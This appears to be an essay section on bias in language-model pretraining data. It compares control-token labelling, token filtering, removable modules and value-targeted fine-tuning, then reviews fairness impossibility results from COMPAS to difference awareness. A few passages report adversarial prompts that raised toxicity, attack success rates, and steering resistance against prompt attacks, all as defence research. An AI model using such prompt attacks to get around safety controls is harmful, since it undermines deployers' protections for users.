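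Developers also have a newer reason to keep more text, unrelated to bias. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared unfiltered Common Crawl with filtered versions of it, shrinking the datasets in proportion and then increasing the computing power used to train on each. With enough computing power, the unfiltered text gave the best results. The Dolma team's small test models generally did better when trained on heavily filtered text, which suggests that Mohri's result depends on having ample computing power. Mohri studied low-quality text in general, so his finding weakens the objection that bad pages make a model less capable, but it doesn't show how those pages affect what the model writes about women or migrants.

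### Learning about racism and learning to oppose it

The Llama 2 approach assumes that a developer can teach a model about abuse first and how to behave afterwards. Jeff Wu, whose job included work on fine-tuning, set out this assumption in *Filtering vs Finetuning* (2021), where he described pretraining as "learning knowledge" and fine-tuning as "learning behavior".

Wu imagined a developer trying to build an anti-racist model. The developer could delete racist documents, but a user could still ask for an essay defending a racist thesis. The model might write a passable one, because it has learned how essays work from other documents, some of which may contain similar claims. If the developer instead keeps the racist documents and fine-tunes the model to argue against such a thesis, the fine-tuning directly trains the model to handle the request. Wu compared this to teaching a child about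 racism and how to combat it instead of sheltering the child from the subject, though he called the comparison "a very imperfect analogy".

Wu conceded that fine-tuning was not the easier option. Someone has to produce good examples, probably with people checking them, and decide how the model should behave in difficult cases. A developer who filters can avoid some of these decisions by deleting anything doubtful. Wu thought this only postpones the problem, because the developer still hasn't said what the model should do, and the training data may contain few examples of the behaviour the developer wants.

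He also predicted that as models got better at generalising, they would more easily work out the intent behind a racist essay without having been trained on one, so filtering would work less well. He expected them to need fewer examples to pick up the values a developer wants to teach, so fine-tuning would work better. At the time, he had no strong opinion about the best fix, but he thought pretraining data clearly needed improvement.

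Later work supports his distinction more than it supports a general preference for fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering gave durable protection against unwanted biological knowledge, and contrasted this with weaker results for toxicity and compliance with harmful requests. A model can assemble an insult from ordinary words without needing specialist documents.

The distinction is harder to apply to stereotypes. A model that has learned that "nurse" usually goes with "she" has learned something about its training texts, but the same association makes it write "she". In Wu's example, the user also asks openly for racist text, so the developer knows which request to train against. A CV sorter can misclassify female surgeons without being asked to. This bias shows up only when someone compares the results for many applicants, and until then the developer has no obvious example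 to put in the fine-tuning data.

### Bias that carries information

Correcting a model can also remove something true. Deery and Bailey (2022), in *The Bias Dilemma*, distinguish descriptive accuracy (representing something as it is) from normative correctness (representing it as it ought to be). They imagine a camera, the iBlur, that blurs anything morally objectionable. If it photographed a man robbing a shop, it would blur the robber, and the police would lose their evidence. A language model that has learned sexist associations from sexist writing is normatively incorrect because it is descriptively accurate about how people write.

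Developers therefore face a dilemma. Debiasing a model may discard information that is accurate and sometimes ethically useful, as a recording of a boss's racist remarks is useful to an employee who complains. But leaving the bias in risks spreading it. Deery and Bailey describe two ways this happens. A model's output can reach many more people than the writers it learned from did, and repetition makes people more inclined to believe a claim. Those people then write more biased text, which later models learn from.

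They prefer to control the outputs, and compare this to orchestras holding auditions behind a screen, which keeps the panel's prejudice from affecting the result even though the prejudice remains. How much control is appropriate depends on the task. Speech-recognition software should transcribe the dictated sentence "A proper wife should be as obedient as a slave" exactly. A translation system has slightly more freedom in its phrasing but must keep the meaning. A captioning system shown a photograph of a woman kitesurfing should never produce "A disobedient wife", even if its training data contained that caption. A chat assistant asked how obedient a wife should be needs even tighter limits. A deployer can write a rule for each of these systems, but no single rule for the base model would suit them all.

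One of Deery and Bailey's own cases shows how shallow an output correction can be. Turkish uses the same pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she", and Google Translate used to render "O bir doktor" as "He is a doctor". In 2018 Google changed the system to offer both translations. When Deery and Bailey later translated "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into Turkish and back, the system returned "She is a nurse", although the Turkish text identifies John's sibling as male. Google had corrected the isolated sentence, but the system's association of nursing with women still overrode the context in a longer text.

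The orchestra's screen works because it removes one piece of information at a single, known point. Bias can appear in far more places in language, and a deployer has to anticipate each one. Deery and Bailey's argument is most convincing for transcription, translation and research, where altering the content defeats the purpose. It is weaker where the product makes decisions about people. Their defence also covers only bias that accurately reflects how people write. They set aside bias from a badly drawn sample, and if Bender and Rogers are right about the web, much of the bias a base model learns may be of that kind.

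### What makes a bias "known"

The case for a broad base model depends on someone being able to find its faults. Resnik (2024) found it hard to identify an agreed definition of bias. In *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, he argues that bias follows so directly from the design of current language models that developers cannot avoid it. If he is right, no filter will produce an unbiased base model, and every deployer will have to correct some bias. But his argument offers no assurance that the correction will succeed, since the adapted system still has the same design.

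Measurements can mislead even when the definition is clear. The most famous evidence of bias in word vectors is the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". As Deery and Bailey note, critics have pointed out that some programs that complete such analogies cannot return a word from the question, so they cannot give the obvious unbiased answer, "computer programmer", however the model represents women. The Gopher team measured links between gender and occupations by having the model complete sentence templates, and found that changing the verb from "was" to "is" changed the pattern of results. They also warned that toxicity classifiers give higher scores to harmless sentences that mention certain groups.

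The developer then has to share its measurements with the deployer. Meta published its pronoun counts and toxicity estimate for Llama 2, and warned that the groups in its bias test might not cover what a particular application needed. Its public summary for Muse Spark contains nothing comparable. Many deployers probably get less than Meta published for Llama 2, given the complaints about undocumented base models in the survey by Ajibode and colleagues.

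Good documentation still leaves most of the work to the deployer. A recruitment firm that knows how often "he" and "she" appeared in the training data doesn't know whether its CV sorter misfiles female surgeons. It would have to test the sorter on pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex, correct any bias it found, and repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the prompt. The firm is also less likely to notice a fault than the clinic with the missing medical text, whose service would stop working. A biased CV sorter still produces shortlists, and the applicants it misfiles aren't the firm's customers.

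## Methods that keep the choice open for each use

Several research groups have looked for an option between filtering before training and leaving every correction to the deployer. They train a model once and let someone choose later how much the contested text should influence it. Some mark the text so that the model learns to treat it as a separate kind of text. Others confine what the model learns from it to a part of the network that an engineer can switch off.

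Somebody still has to sort the text before training, and how much a sorting mistake matters depends on the method. Researchers have tested most of these methods on subjects like medicine, biology and computer code, and much less on abuse or stereotypes.

### Labelling toxic text instead of deleting it

The simplest method puts a label in front of each passage, and the model learns what tends to follow that label. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, call this conditional training. They split 1.95 million documents into sentences and used a classifier to score each sentence for toxicity. Based on the score, they put a control token, a special marker meaning "good" or "bad", before each sentence. The model trained on all of the text, including the markers. When an engineer later places the "good" marker at the start of the input, the model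 continues with the kind of sentence that followed this marker in training.

A formula in Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, helps to explain why the label makes a difference. An ordinary model has to guess from the text so far what kind of text it is continuing. If *f* stands for the kind, the model's prediction is

*P*(next word | text so far) = Σ over *f* of *P*(next word | text so far, *f*) × *P*(*f* | text so far).

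The last factor is the model's guess at the label, and whoever writes the prompt can shift it. After a page of insults, for example, the model gives more weight to the toxic label. If an engineer supplies the label, the guess drops out and only *P*(next word | text so far, *f*) remains.

Suppose the next word is an insult 30% of the time in toxic text and 0.1% of the time in civil text. The formula gives the following results for these invented figures.

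| Prompt | Model's guess that the text is toxic | Chance of an insult, no label | Chance of an insult, "good" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Hostile | 60% | 18% | 0.1% |

The last column is oversimplified. The formula still includes the text so far, so a hostile prompt can make an insult more likely even under the "good" label. Korbak and colleagues saw this when they had another language model write prompts designed to provoke abuse. The labelled model's toxicity scores kept rising over ten rounds, though they remained up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's.

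Without hostile prompts, labelling cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the labelled model roughly matched the ordinary one on tests of language understanding. Filtering the same data also reduced toxicity, but it made the model somewhat less accurate. Labelling requires a classifier to process every sentence, though this takes little compute compared with pretraining because the classifier can be much smaller than the model. The labelled model's writing was also slightly less varied.

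The labels worked best when the model saw them from the beginning of training. The team also gave other models ordinary text first and labelled text only for the last half or last tenth of training. These models did worse, and the shorter the labelled stage, the worse the result. So a deployer probably can't add an equally good switch to a finished model, and the developer has to build it in.

These models had only 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), which was very small even for 2023. That same year, Google used control tokens in a much larger model, PaLM 2. According to Arnett and colleagues, Google labelled a subset of the training data with scores from a fixed version of Perspective, its toxicity-scoring service. Korbak and colleagues describe the results for toxicity as good, which suggests that developers don't need to label all their data.

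Whoever controls the start of the text can choose the marker. A company that runs a model on its own computers can insert the "good" marker before every request. With an open-weight model, anyone can insert the "bad" one. Having both options is useful for a moderation tool or an archive because the abusive text is still available to the model. A moderation tool could in principle compare how likely a comment is after each marker. The makers of a children's tutor might prefer a model without the "bad" option.

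Wrong labels do less damage than wrong deletions, but they still do some. If the classifier marks a polite sneer as "good", the model learns to write polite sneers in its good setting. If it marks harmless text in a minority dialect as "bad", the model learns to avoid the dialect in that setting. A deployer can get the dialect back by switching to "bad", but the model then produces abusive text too.

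Some labels need no classifier. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained on text together with its website's address. When the researchers put Wikipedia's address at the start of a prompt, the models wrote less toxic text. This also had some effect on an ordinary model, but a smaller one. Crawlers already record addresses, so this label takes almost no extra work. But it is crude, because an address describes a whole site, and the translation system from the earlier example needs the insult in a threatening letter whatever site the letter comes from.

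A label can also help a model avoid harmful text as it writes. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a tag into harmful passages in the training data, so that their model learned to predict the tag where harmful text was likely. While the model writes, a search program compares possible continuations and favours those that make the tag improbable. The success rate of attacks on a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, though only part of this reduction came from the tag, because the model's training also included filtering, rewriting and refusals.

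### From two labels to 844

All these schemes commit the developer to a set of labels. If the developer labels the corpus for toxicity and a deployer later needs to control something else, such as religious stereotypes, the developer has to relabel the corpus and repeat the training. Castillo and colleagues call this problem "pre-committing" and tried to reduce it by providing far more labels than any one deployer would need.

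The labels came from 65,536 features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into patterns that people can often describe in words. The researchers used a language model to help discard vague or inconsistent features, then grouped near-synonyms and picked the groups that best covered the corpus. This left 844 labels, each with a description. Each 128-token segment of the training text received its own set of labels, including some for things it did not contain, so that an engineer can steer away from a subject as well as towards it.

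The new model, Mancelle-3B, also keeps the labels separate from the text, whereas Korbak and colleagues' model puts the marker in the same stream as the user's words. In Mancelle-3B, one network reads the labels and another writes the text. The second network can read from the first but can't alter it, so nothing in a prompt can change the setting directly. The three-billion-parameter model resisted prompt attacks that defeated comparable models steered by prompts or by adjustments to their internal activity. The paper reports that it can be steered about as strongly as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model of similar size, and is much more resistant to attack, with less than 5% of the training tokens.

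The method requires a second network as deep and as wide as the first, and a large model to label the whole corpus. Most deployers could not realistically set 844 labels by hand, so the team built a tool that translates a one-sentence description into label settings. On a scale where 1 means that the settings point in exactly the right direction, simple matching of descriptions scored 0.03 and the trained tool scored 0.41. A company that types "never demean migrants" would therefore get only a rough approximation of the settings it wants. The 844 labels are also fixed once training starts, so a forum can separate a slur quoted in a complaint from one aimed at a user only if some combination of the labels captures the difference.

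### Filtering words instead of documents

Conditional training works on sentences and most filters work on documents, but the unwanted part of a text is often only a few words. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered single tokens. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it without damaging the model's knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

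The researchers first used features from a sparse autoencoder to find examples of medical tokens. They then trained a small classifier to imitate those judgements with little compute. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. After it had scored the whole training corpus, the researchers handled flagged tokens in one of two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads the token but is not trained to predict it. With removal, a blank placeholder replaces the token.

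The same idea would help with the court report in the earlier table, which the stricter threshold removed. A token filter could mask only the words "stupid cow", and the model would still learn about tribunals and damages. But the sneer at the people of the valley contains no words that such a filter would mask, so this method works better for slurs than for stereotypes.

Filtering tokens instead of whole documents made a large difference in medicine because medical terms are scattered widely. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical terms, and in the documents that a document-level filter would have deleted, only about half of the tokens were medical. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens set back the learning of medicine as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for removing documents. The token-filtered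 models scored near chance on two medical exams, lost a little knowledge of biology and kept their other knowledge.

They also gave some alarming answers. When asked how adults usually get botulism, one listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Another, asked how to tell a cold from Covid, discussed cold temperatures. A clinic needs a different version, and even a tutoring company would have to train the model to decline such questions. Rathi and Radford found that the model trained with removed tokens learned to refuse health questions more reliably than an unfiltered one. They doubt that this would work for toxicity, where every word of an insult also appears in innocent sentences.

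When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by flagging many more tokens. This somewhat reduces what the model learns about everything else, but a larger model recovers more of that loss. Precise training labels mattered less, since classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at picking out tokens.

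The developer controls this choice and can change it only slowly, by training the model further. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing the filtered model to the public and training the removed material back in for trusted users, which they expect to be "reasonably efficient". They infer this from an experiment in which starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective and left the models with far more medical knowledge. Most of the benefit therefore comes from filtering early, so a developer could presumably stop filtering later in training and let the model catch up. They did not build a version for trusted users, so they do not report how much training it would take.

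They add that the same retraining would be expensive for an attacker. The operation is much the same in both cases, but the available data, computing power and expertise differ. A small clinic is closer to the attacker than to the developer in all three. Unless the developer offers a medical version, the clinic is not much better off than with an ordinary filter.

### Putting data in parts that come out

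A quicker method would be to turn off whatever the model had learned from one collection of text. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) does this with a mixture of experts, a model that contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. FlexOlmo trains the experts separately, whereas developers normally train them together on all the data.

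Each dataset owner starts with the same public model, freezes it and trains one new expert beside it. Because every expert is trained to work with the same frozen model, the experts also work with one another when combined. Each expert has its own row in the router, a vector that starts as a summary of the expert's data. An engineer can withdraw a dataset by removing its expert and router row, which leaves no trace of the dataset in the combined model.

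The full version of FlexOlmo combined a public web corpus with seven other collections, including news, code and Reddit posts. It averaged 52.4 across a wide range of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and barely changed elsewhere. This flexibility requires a larger model, with 37 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active at a time, compared with seven billion in the public model. In a smaller comparison, a conventional mixture of experts trained on all the data together, with twice the computation, scored 51.5 against FlexOlmo's 47.8.

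Shi and colleagues propose that a research team could switch on toxic content to classify abuse while a product for the general public leaves it off, but they did not test this. Their public corpus comes from Common Crawl, so the public model has already been trained on a good deal of abusive text, and removing a "toxic" expert would not undo that training. The guarantee covers only data that developers have set apart, so they would have to sort the whole crawl first. Any toxic page they missed would still be used to train the public model, which cannot be removed.

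Another line of work deals with this weakness. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of a single network for an unwanted subject and control which parts of the network learn from which text:

- When a passage carries the label for that subject, only the reserved part learns from it.
- When a passage is clearly about something else, the reserved part is off, so the rest learns to manage without it.
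- When nobody is sure, the whole network trains normally.

After training, an engineer sets the reserved part to zero, which gives the developer two models from one run, one with the subject and one without. In a test on Wikipedia, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. The model needed about 5–6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

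The method still works when some of the data is unlabelled. In another test, the researchers trained a model on stories in Spanish and English, left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, and then tried to remove the model's Spanish. Afterwards, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. If a filter had missed the same passages, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. The method seems to work because, once the reserved part of the model has learned some Spanish, most of what the model learns from further Spanish text is stored there too, whether or not the text is labelled.

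That result is promising for abuse, which classifiers often miss. But Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English, and the models were small, with 64 million and 254 million parameters.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, took the idea up to five billion parameters and several subjects at once. They added small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language. In each layer, the output for an input *x* is

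*E*<sub>core</sub>(*x*) + *m*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*x*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*x*) + *m*₄*E*₄(*x*),

where *E*<sub>core</sub> is the network that is always on, each other *E* is a module, and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 combinations from one training run. Filtering the data to the same end takes a separate run for each combination. Engineers can even set an *m* between 0 and 1, which brings the subject back by degrees.

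With full labels, the modular model came close to separately filtered models in both what it kept and what it lost. The difference between having and lacking a subject also grew with model size. The team then hid the labels of half the training data and measured what the models retained of the removed subjects, as the share of a normal training run an ordinary model would need to predict text on those subjects equally well. This share was 85% for the filtered models and 60% for the modular model. The 60% figure is high partly because much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is ordinary English.

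The developer decides which modules to switch on for which customer. It could also delete some before publishing the weights so that nobody downstream could switch them on. Roland and colleagues don't know what happens to the separation when a developer then trains the model to follow instructions, which nearly every product requires. They tested the two largest sizes only once each, and a five-billion-parameter model is still small.

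Bias is harder to separate, because the ordinary texts that link nurses with women also teach the model what nurses do. The researchers acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one. A developer could put openly hateful pages in a module and switch it off for the tutor, but the core would still learn from ordinary texts to refer to a nurse as "she".

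### Small datasets that teach chosen values

Deployers can use a labelled corpus or a removable module only if the model's developer provided one. If they can fine-tune the model, they can instead adapt it with a small set of examples. Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison proposed a method for this in 2021, when both worked at OpenAI. A team lists sensitive topics, describes how the model should respond to each, and writes questions with answers that match those descriptions. It fine-tunes the model on these examples, tests it, and adds more examples where the model still responds badly. Solaiman and Dennison adapted GPT-3 with fewer than 100 examples.

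The team has to agree on what counts as a good answer, but it doesn't have to label the pretraining data. Choosing good answers is a decision about values, and teams can make it differently. The tutor's makers could write answers that explain to a child why "vermin" is cruel, while the archive's makers could write ones that quote an 1890s editorial in full and give its date. With so few examples, one badly judged answer may have a noticeable effect, but rewriting it and training again takes little effort.

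This approach is weak because the base model has already learned whatever was in its data. Korbak and colleagues count it among the methods limited by large models' resistance to forgetting. In their comparison, feedback throughout pretraining worked better than fine-tuning, although they used very small models and a different kind of fine-tuning. A hundred examples also cover only the topics somebody thought of, so they could easily miss a hidden fault like the CV sorter's.

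Later projects still write text to express chosen values, but some now use it in pretraining and on a much larger scale. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, described by Castillo and colleagues, adds first-person reflections to the pretraining data to give the model a particular character. Maini and colleagues turned harmful web pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and then into articles with a moral lesson. They also used a language model to rewrite over 100 billion tokens of doubtful text with added context.

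Text written for pretraining reaches every deployer, so it again imposes one fixed rule on all uses. One of Maini and colleagues' examples is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The original caption describes the victims and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent gently explains that it comes from a painful time when people did hurtful things to others. The tutor's makers might want this version. A historian would want the place, the year and the trade in souvenirs, none of which appear in the opening exchange that the paper prints. If the developer keeps only the rewritten page, the archive can't recover the caption by changing a setting.

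## Whether one standard of bias can serve every use

A developer that debiases its training data only once needs a standard of bias that suits everyone. The tutor's makers and the historian want different captions for the same photograph, but they may differ only about tone. A single standard is harder to find for decisions about people, because an employer, a court and a hospital can all want equal treatment but mean different things by it. Researchers have proved that some of these meanings conflict.

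### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who had not gone on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races, because about the same proportion of black and white defendants with that rating reoffended.

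Both findings were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how with an equation that holds for any group and any yes-or-no test:

*FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR*

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who have the property the test looks for (here, those who will reoffend).
- *TPR*, the true positive rate, is the share of those people whom the test flags.
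- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of everyone else whom the test flags by mistake.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of flagged people who really have the property.

If two groups have different base rates, the first fraction differs between them, so at least one of the other quantities must differ too. For example, a test could have the same true and false positive rates for two invented groups of 1,000 people each.

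| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Correctly flagged (*TPR* = 0.8) | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged (*FPR* = 0.1) | 50 | 80 |
| Precision | 400 / 450 = 0.89 | 160 / 240 = 0.67 |

A flag is wrong one time in nine for group A and one time in three for group B. The designer could try to raise the precision for group B to 0.89 while still catching 80% of reoffenders. The equation would then give group B a false positive rate of 0.25 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.025. Flags would be equally reliable for both groups, but a person who would not reoffend would be four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

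In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and the true positive rate had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would still have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the black defendants who reoffended.

The conflict affects probability scores as well as yes-or-no tests. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, set three conditions for such scores. A score of 70% should mean a 70% chance in each group. People who have the predicted property should get the same average score whichever group they belong to, and so should people who don't have it. They proved that a method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups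 have equal base rates. The proof applies whether the predictions come from a judge's intuition or a computer program. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023) found that many models satisfied seemingly incompatible measures when the conditions were relaxed slightly. This is consistent with the proof. If group A's base rate were 22% instead of 50%, the test in the table would have a precision of 0.69 for group A and 0.67 for group B, and few people would object to that difference. The conflict is serious where base rates are far apart, which is often where a history of discrimination has made people most concerned about fairness.

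### Choosing which errors to equalise

Mathematics can't settle which measure to give up, so the choice has to depend on what happens to the people the test flags. When a CV screen wrongly rejects someone, that person's chances end, whereas a wrong acceptance only means an extra interview for the employer. A court tool that wrongly rates someone as dangerous may keep them in jail. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, use these two cases to argue that the importance of each error must be judged by its social context.

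Another measure, equal selection rates, requires a test to pick the same proportion of each group. Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring and university admissions, where an employer or a regulator may want proportional results, but difficult to justify for predicting crime. Even the same kind of score can need different treatment depending on its use. Some American federal courts use a risk score to decide who needs support after conviction. A high score then brings help, so the people with reason to complain are those who are wrongly scored low.

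The same applies to the earlier examples. If the forum's moderation tool deletes flagged comments immediately, its makers should worry most about whose harmless comments it deletes. If it sends them to a human moderator, missed abuse may matter more. The archive search makes no decision about anyone, so it's hard to say what equal false positive rates would mean there.

### What carries over to training data

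The proofs apply directly to the filter that selects the text and to any classifier that someone later builds on the model. The corpus itself has no false positive rate, because it doesn't classify anyone. The proofs therefore don't show that balancing a corpus is impossible or pointless.

Suppose a toxicity filter with the error rates in the table is used on two forums. Half the posts on the first forum are abusive, compared with a fifth on the second. One in nine of the posts the filter deletes from the first forum will be harmless, compared with one in three from the second. A developer can adjust the filter to make these proportions equal, but it will then wrongly delete a larger share of the first forum's harmless posts than of the second's.

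A separate question is whether a developer can process data so that every classifier later built on it is fair. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no fixed way of representing data can guarantee this across different tasks. Whether selection rates are equal depends on who applies, which the designer can't know in advance. The training data might contain 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another, while a bank branch has 80 applicants from the first and 37 from the second. Whether error rates are equal depends on the correct answers, which change with the task. Except in trivial cases, no representation can allow accurate predictions for two different tasks and also guarantee equal error rates in both.

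Lechner and colleagues point out that earlier papers reporting success had assumed the designer could see the data for the task. That assumption fits a bank preparing its own loan records much better than a company crawling the web. *Fair Representation* (2021) partly addresses this problem by reporting approximate guarantees for several measures on unknown tasks, but the exact guarantees hold only when base rates are equal.

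These results concern guarantees, which must hold even against someone who is trying to discriminate. A deployer who wants a fair system and tests for it is in a much better position, and a developer can make unfair results less likely without eliminating them. So the proofs show that data can't be guaranteed fair for every purpose, but they leave open whether cleaning the data helps.

A bank can delete the column for sex from its loan records, though other columns may still reveal it. Web text has no such column, because facts about sex are mixed into ordinary sentences, and a language model learns them along with everything else. Resnik compares three statements about nurses: they work in healthcare, they probably wear blue at work, and they probably wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word "nurse" means. The second happens to be true, and a program may reasonably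 use it to recognise a nurse. The third is also statistically true, but someone who used it to guess which guests at a party were nurses would be stereotyping. Someone has to decide which uses are acceptable, because word frequencies don't show it, and the answer depends on what the model is doing.

### Why "fair" doesn't travel

Selbst and colleagues think programmers' preference for reusable code misleads people who work on fairness, a mistake they call the portability trap. A model that represents one court well, including its judges and local concerns, may not suit another court, let alone an employer. They compare such a model to French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa because the engineers hadn't considered how villagers would share power or how anyone would meter and pay for it.

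The people who use a system can undo its fairness too. A company might guarantee that a risk tool treats defendants of different races almost equally if judges follow its recommendations. That guarantee may be worthless if judges follow only some of the recommendations and depart from the rest in a biased way. Fairness can depend on reasons as well as results. An employer who dismisses someone because of race has done wrong, even if the same dismissal would have been fine for another reason, and comparing outcomes alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

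This argument counts against every fixed standard, including one that a deployer sets for a single use. Ideas about fairness change within a hospital or a court, as well as from one to the other. A deployer can revise its standard faster than a developer can retrain a base model, but only if someone keeps checking whether the standard still fits.

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, apply similar reasoning to general-purpose language models and reach a stronger conclusion. They argue that such a model can't be fair in the strict technical sense even on one serious measure. Each combination of a population, a use and a personal characteristic may need its own standard, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. Ignoring personal characteristics doesn't work either, because they appear throughout the text. In one example, a traveller finds South America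 easy because she was raised in Portugal, and deleting the mention of Portugal would remove the explanation. Removing every characteristic that might matter to anyone would leave little for a model to learn from. A system built from two fair models can also still be unfair.

The title overstates what the argument shows. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that nobody has measured how far real systems can partly satisfy the measures. Their main formal support for the claim about many contexts comes from Lechner and colleagues, whose result concerns guarantees. The rest of their case is about practical difficulties, which can change. Most users would be better off with a model that was reasonably fair in its fifty most common uses, even if it were still "impossible" to call that model fair in general. Anthis and colleagues themselves suggest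 that models may eventually follow a general instruction to apply the right standard in each context.

Demir, Shen and colleagues at Meta have since tested part of this in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026). They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should change the answer, should not, or could reasonably be treated either way. They then trained a small model to be more helpful, using a second model to score its answers. Ordinary training made the answers better but less even-handed, partly because the scoring model scored identical answers higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person.

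Demir and colleagues' most successful correction took answers written for, say, a woman, reworded them to refer to a man, and compared their scores with those of answers written for a man. Training then discouraged any gap in scores, but only on pairs where gender or race shouldn't matter. Answers became more consistent on those pairs and kept their quality on pairs where the difference did matter, which weakens the claim that correcting a model for one context must damage it for another. Bias still grew during training, but more slowly, and the model was still some way from being fair. Demir and colleagues also describe their labels as contestable. Another team could have made different decisions about when race and gender matter.

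### Patients, caste and skin tone

Medicine has the clearest cases in which treating everyone alike does harm. *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (Keeling, 2023) gives the example of a blood test for long-term sugar levels. High readings are associated with a greater risk of stroke, and among women the association is stronger after age 55. A model trained on too few older women will predict their risk badly. A debiasing rule that removed age and sex from medical text could do similar harm. Anthis and colleagues make the same point about pregnancy, which doctors must consider even though lenders should usually ignore it.

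Other differences in medical records should not affect a prediction. American doctors use words like "resist" and "non-compliant" more often in the notes of black patients. Keeling warns that if prejudice explains part of this, a model that predicts violence from those notes may rate black patients as more dangerous than they are. So one hospital could need a stroke model that uses group differences and a violence model that disregards some of them. A rule for the whole base model can't easily separate the useful differences from the misleading ones, because both are patterns in text.

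A prediction target that looks neutral can also hide a difference between groups. An American program to find patients who needed extra care used the cost of their past treatment as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money is spent on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Anyone who checked only whether the program predicted costs equally well for both groups could have missed this.

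Skin tone means different things in India and the United States, as Rogers observed, but its relevance also depends on the task. A tool that diagnoses skin diseases has to take skin tone into account in both countries, and Keeling notes that such tools can be less accurate on darker skin, typically because too few of the training images show it. A tool that ranks job applicants should ignore skin tone in both countries. But the usual American check, which swaps "Black" for "white" and compares the answers, would reveal little about an Indian recruiter's tool. All the applicants might count as "Asian" in an American dataset, and a surname can suggest someone's caste even if the application never mentions caste. Demir and colleagues' prompts cover only black and white people, and men and women.

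Similar services can need to treat caste in opposite ways. India reserves a share of places at public universities for applicants from historically disadvantaged castes and tribes, so a service that advises applicants has to ask about caste and use the answer. A service that screens tenants for a landlord should not. If a developer removed discussions of caste from the training data to prevent discrimination, the university service might give bad advice. The tenant-screening service could still discriminate if it learned to prefer certain surnames from a landlord's past decisions.

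### When a model should treat groups differently

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested whether models can tell these situations apart. They define "difference awareness" as the ability to recognise a difference between groups when it matters. Of the 37 earlier sets of fairness tests they reviewed, 32 rewarded a model for treating all groups identically. A model can do well on such tests and still ignore differences that matter, as Google's Gemini did when it produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis.

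They wrote 16,000 questions in eight sets. Half the questions in each set call for treating groups differently, and half call for treating them the same. One describes a shop that bans headwear and asks which item it might still refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The right answer is the cap, because American employers must make reasonable allowances for religion. Two scores summarise the results:

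*difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)*

*contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)*

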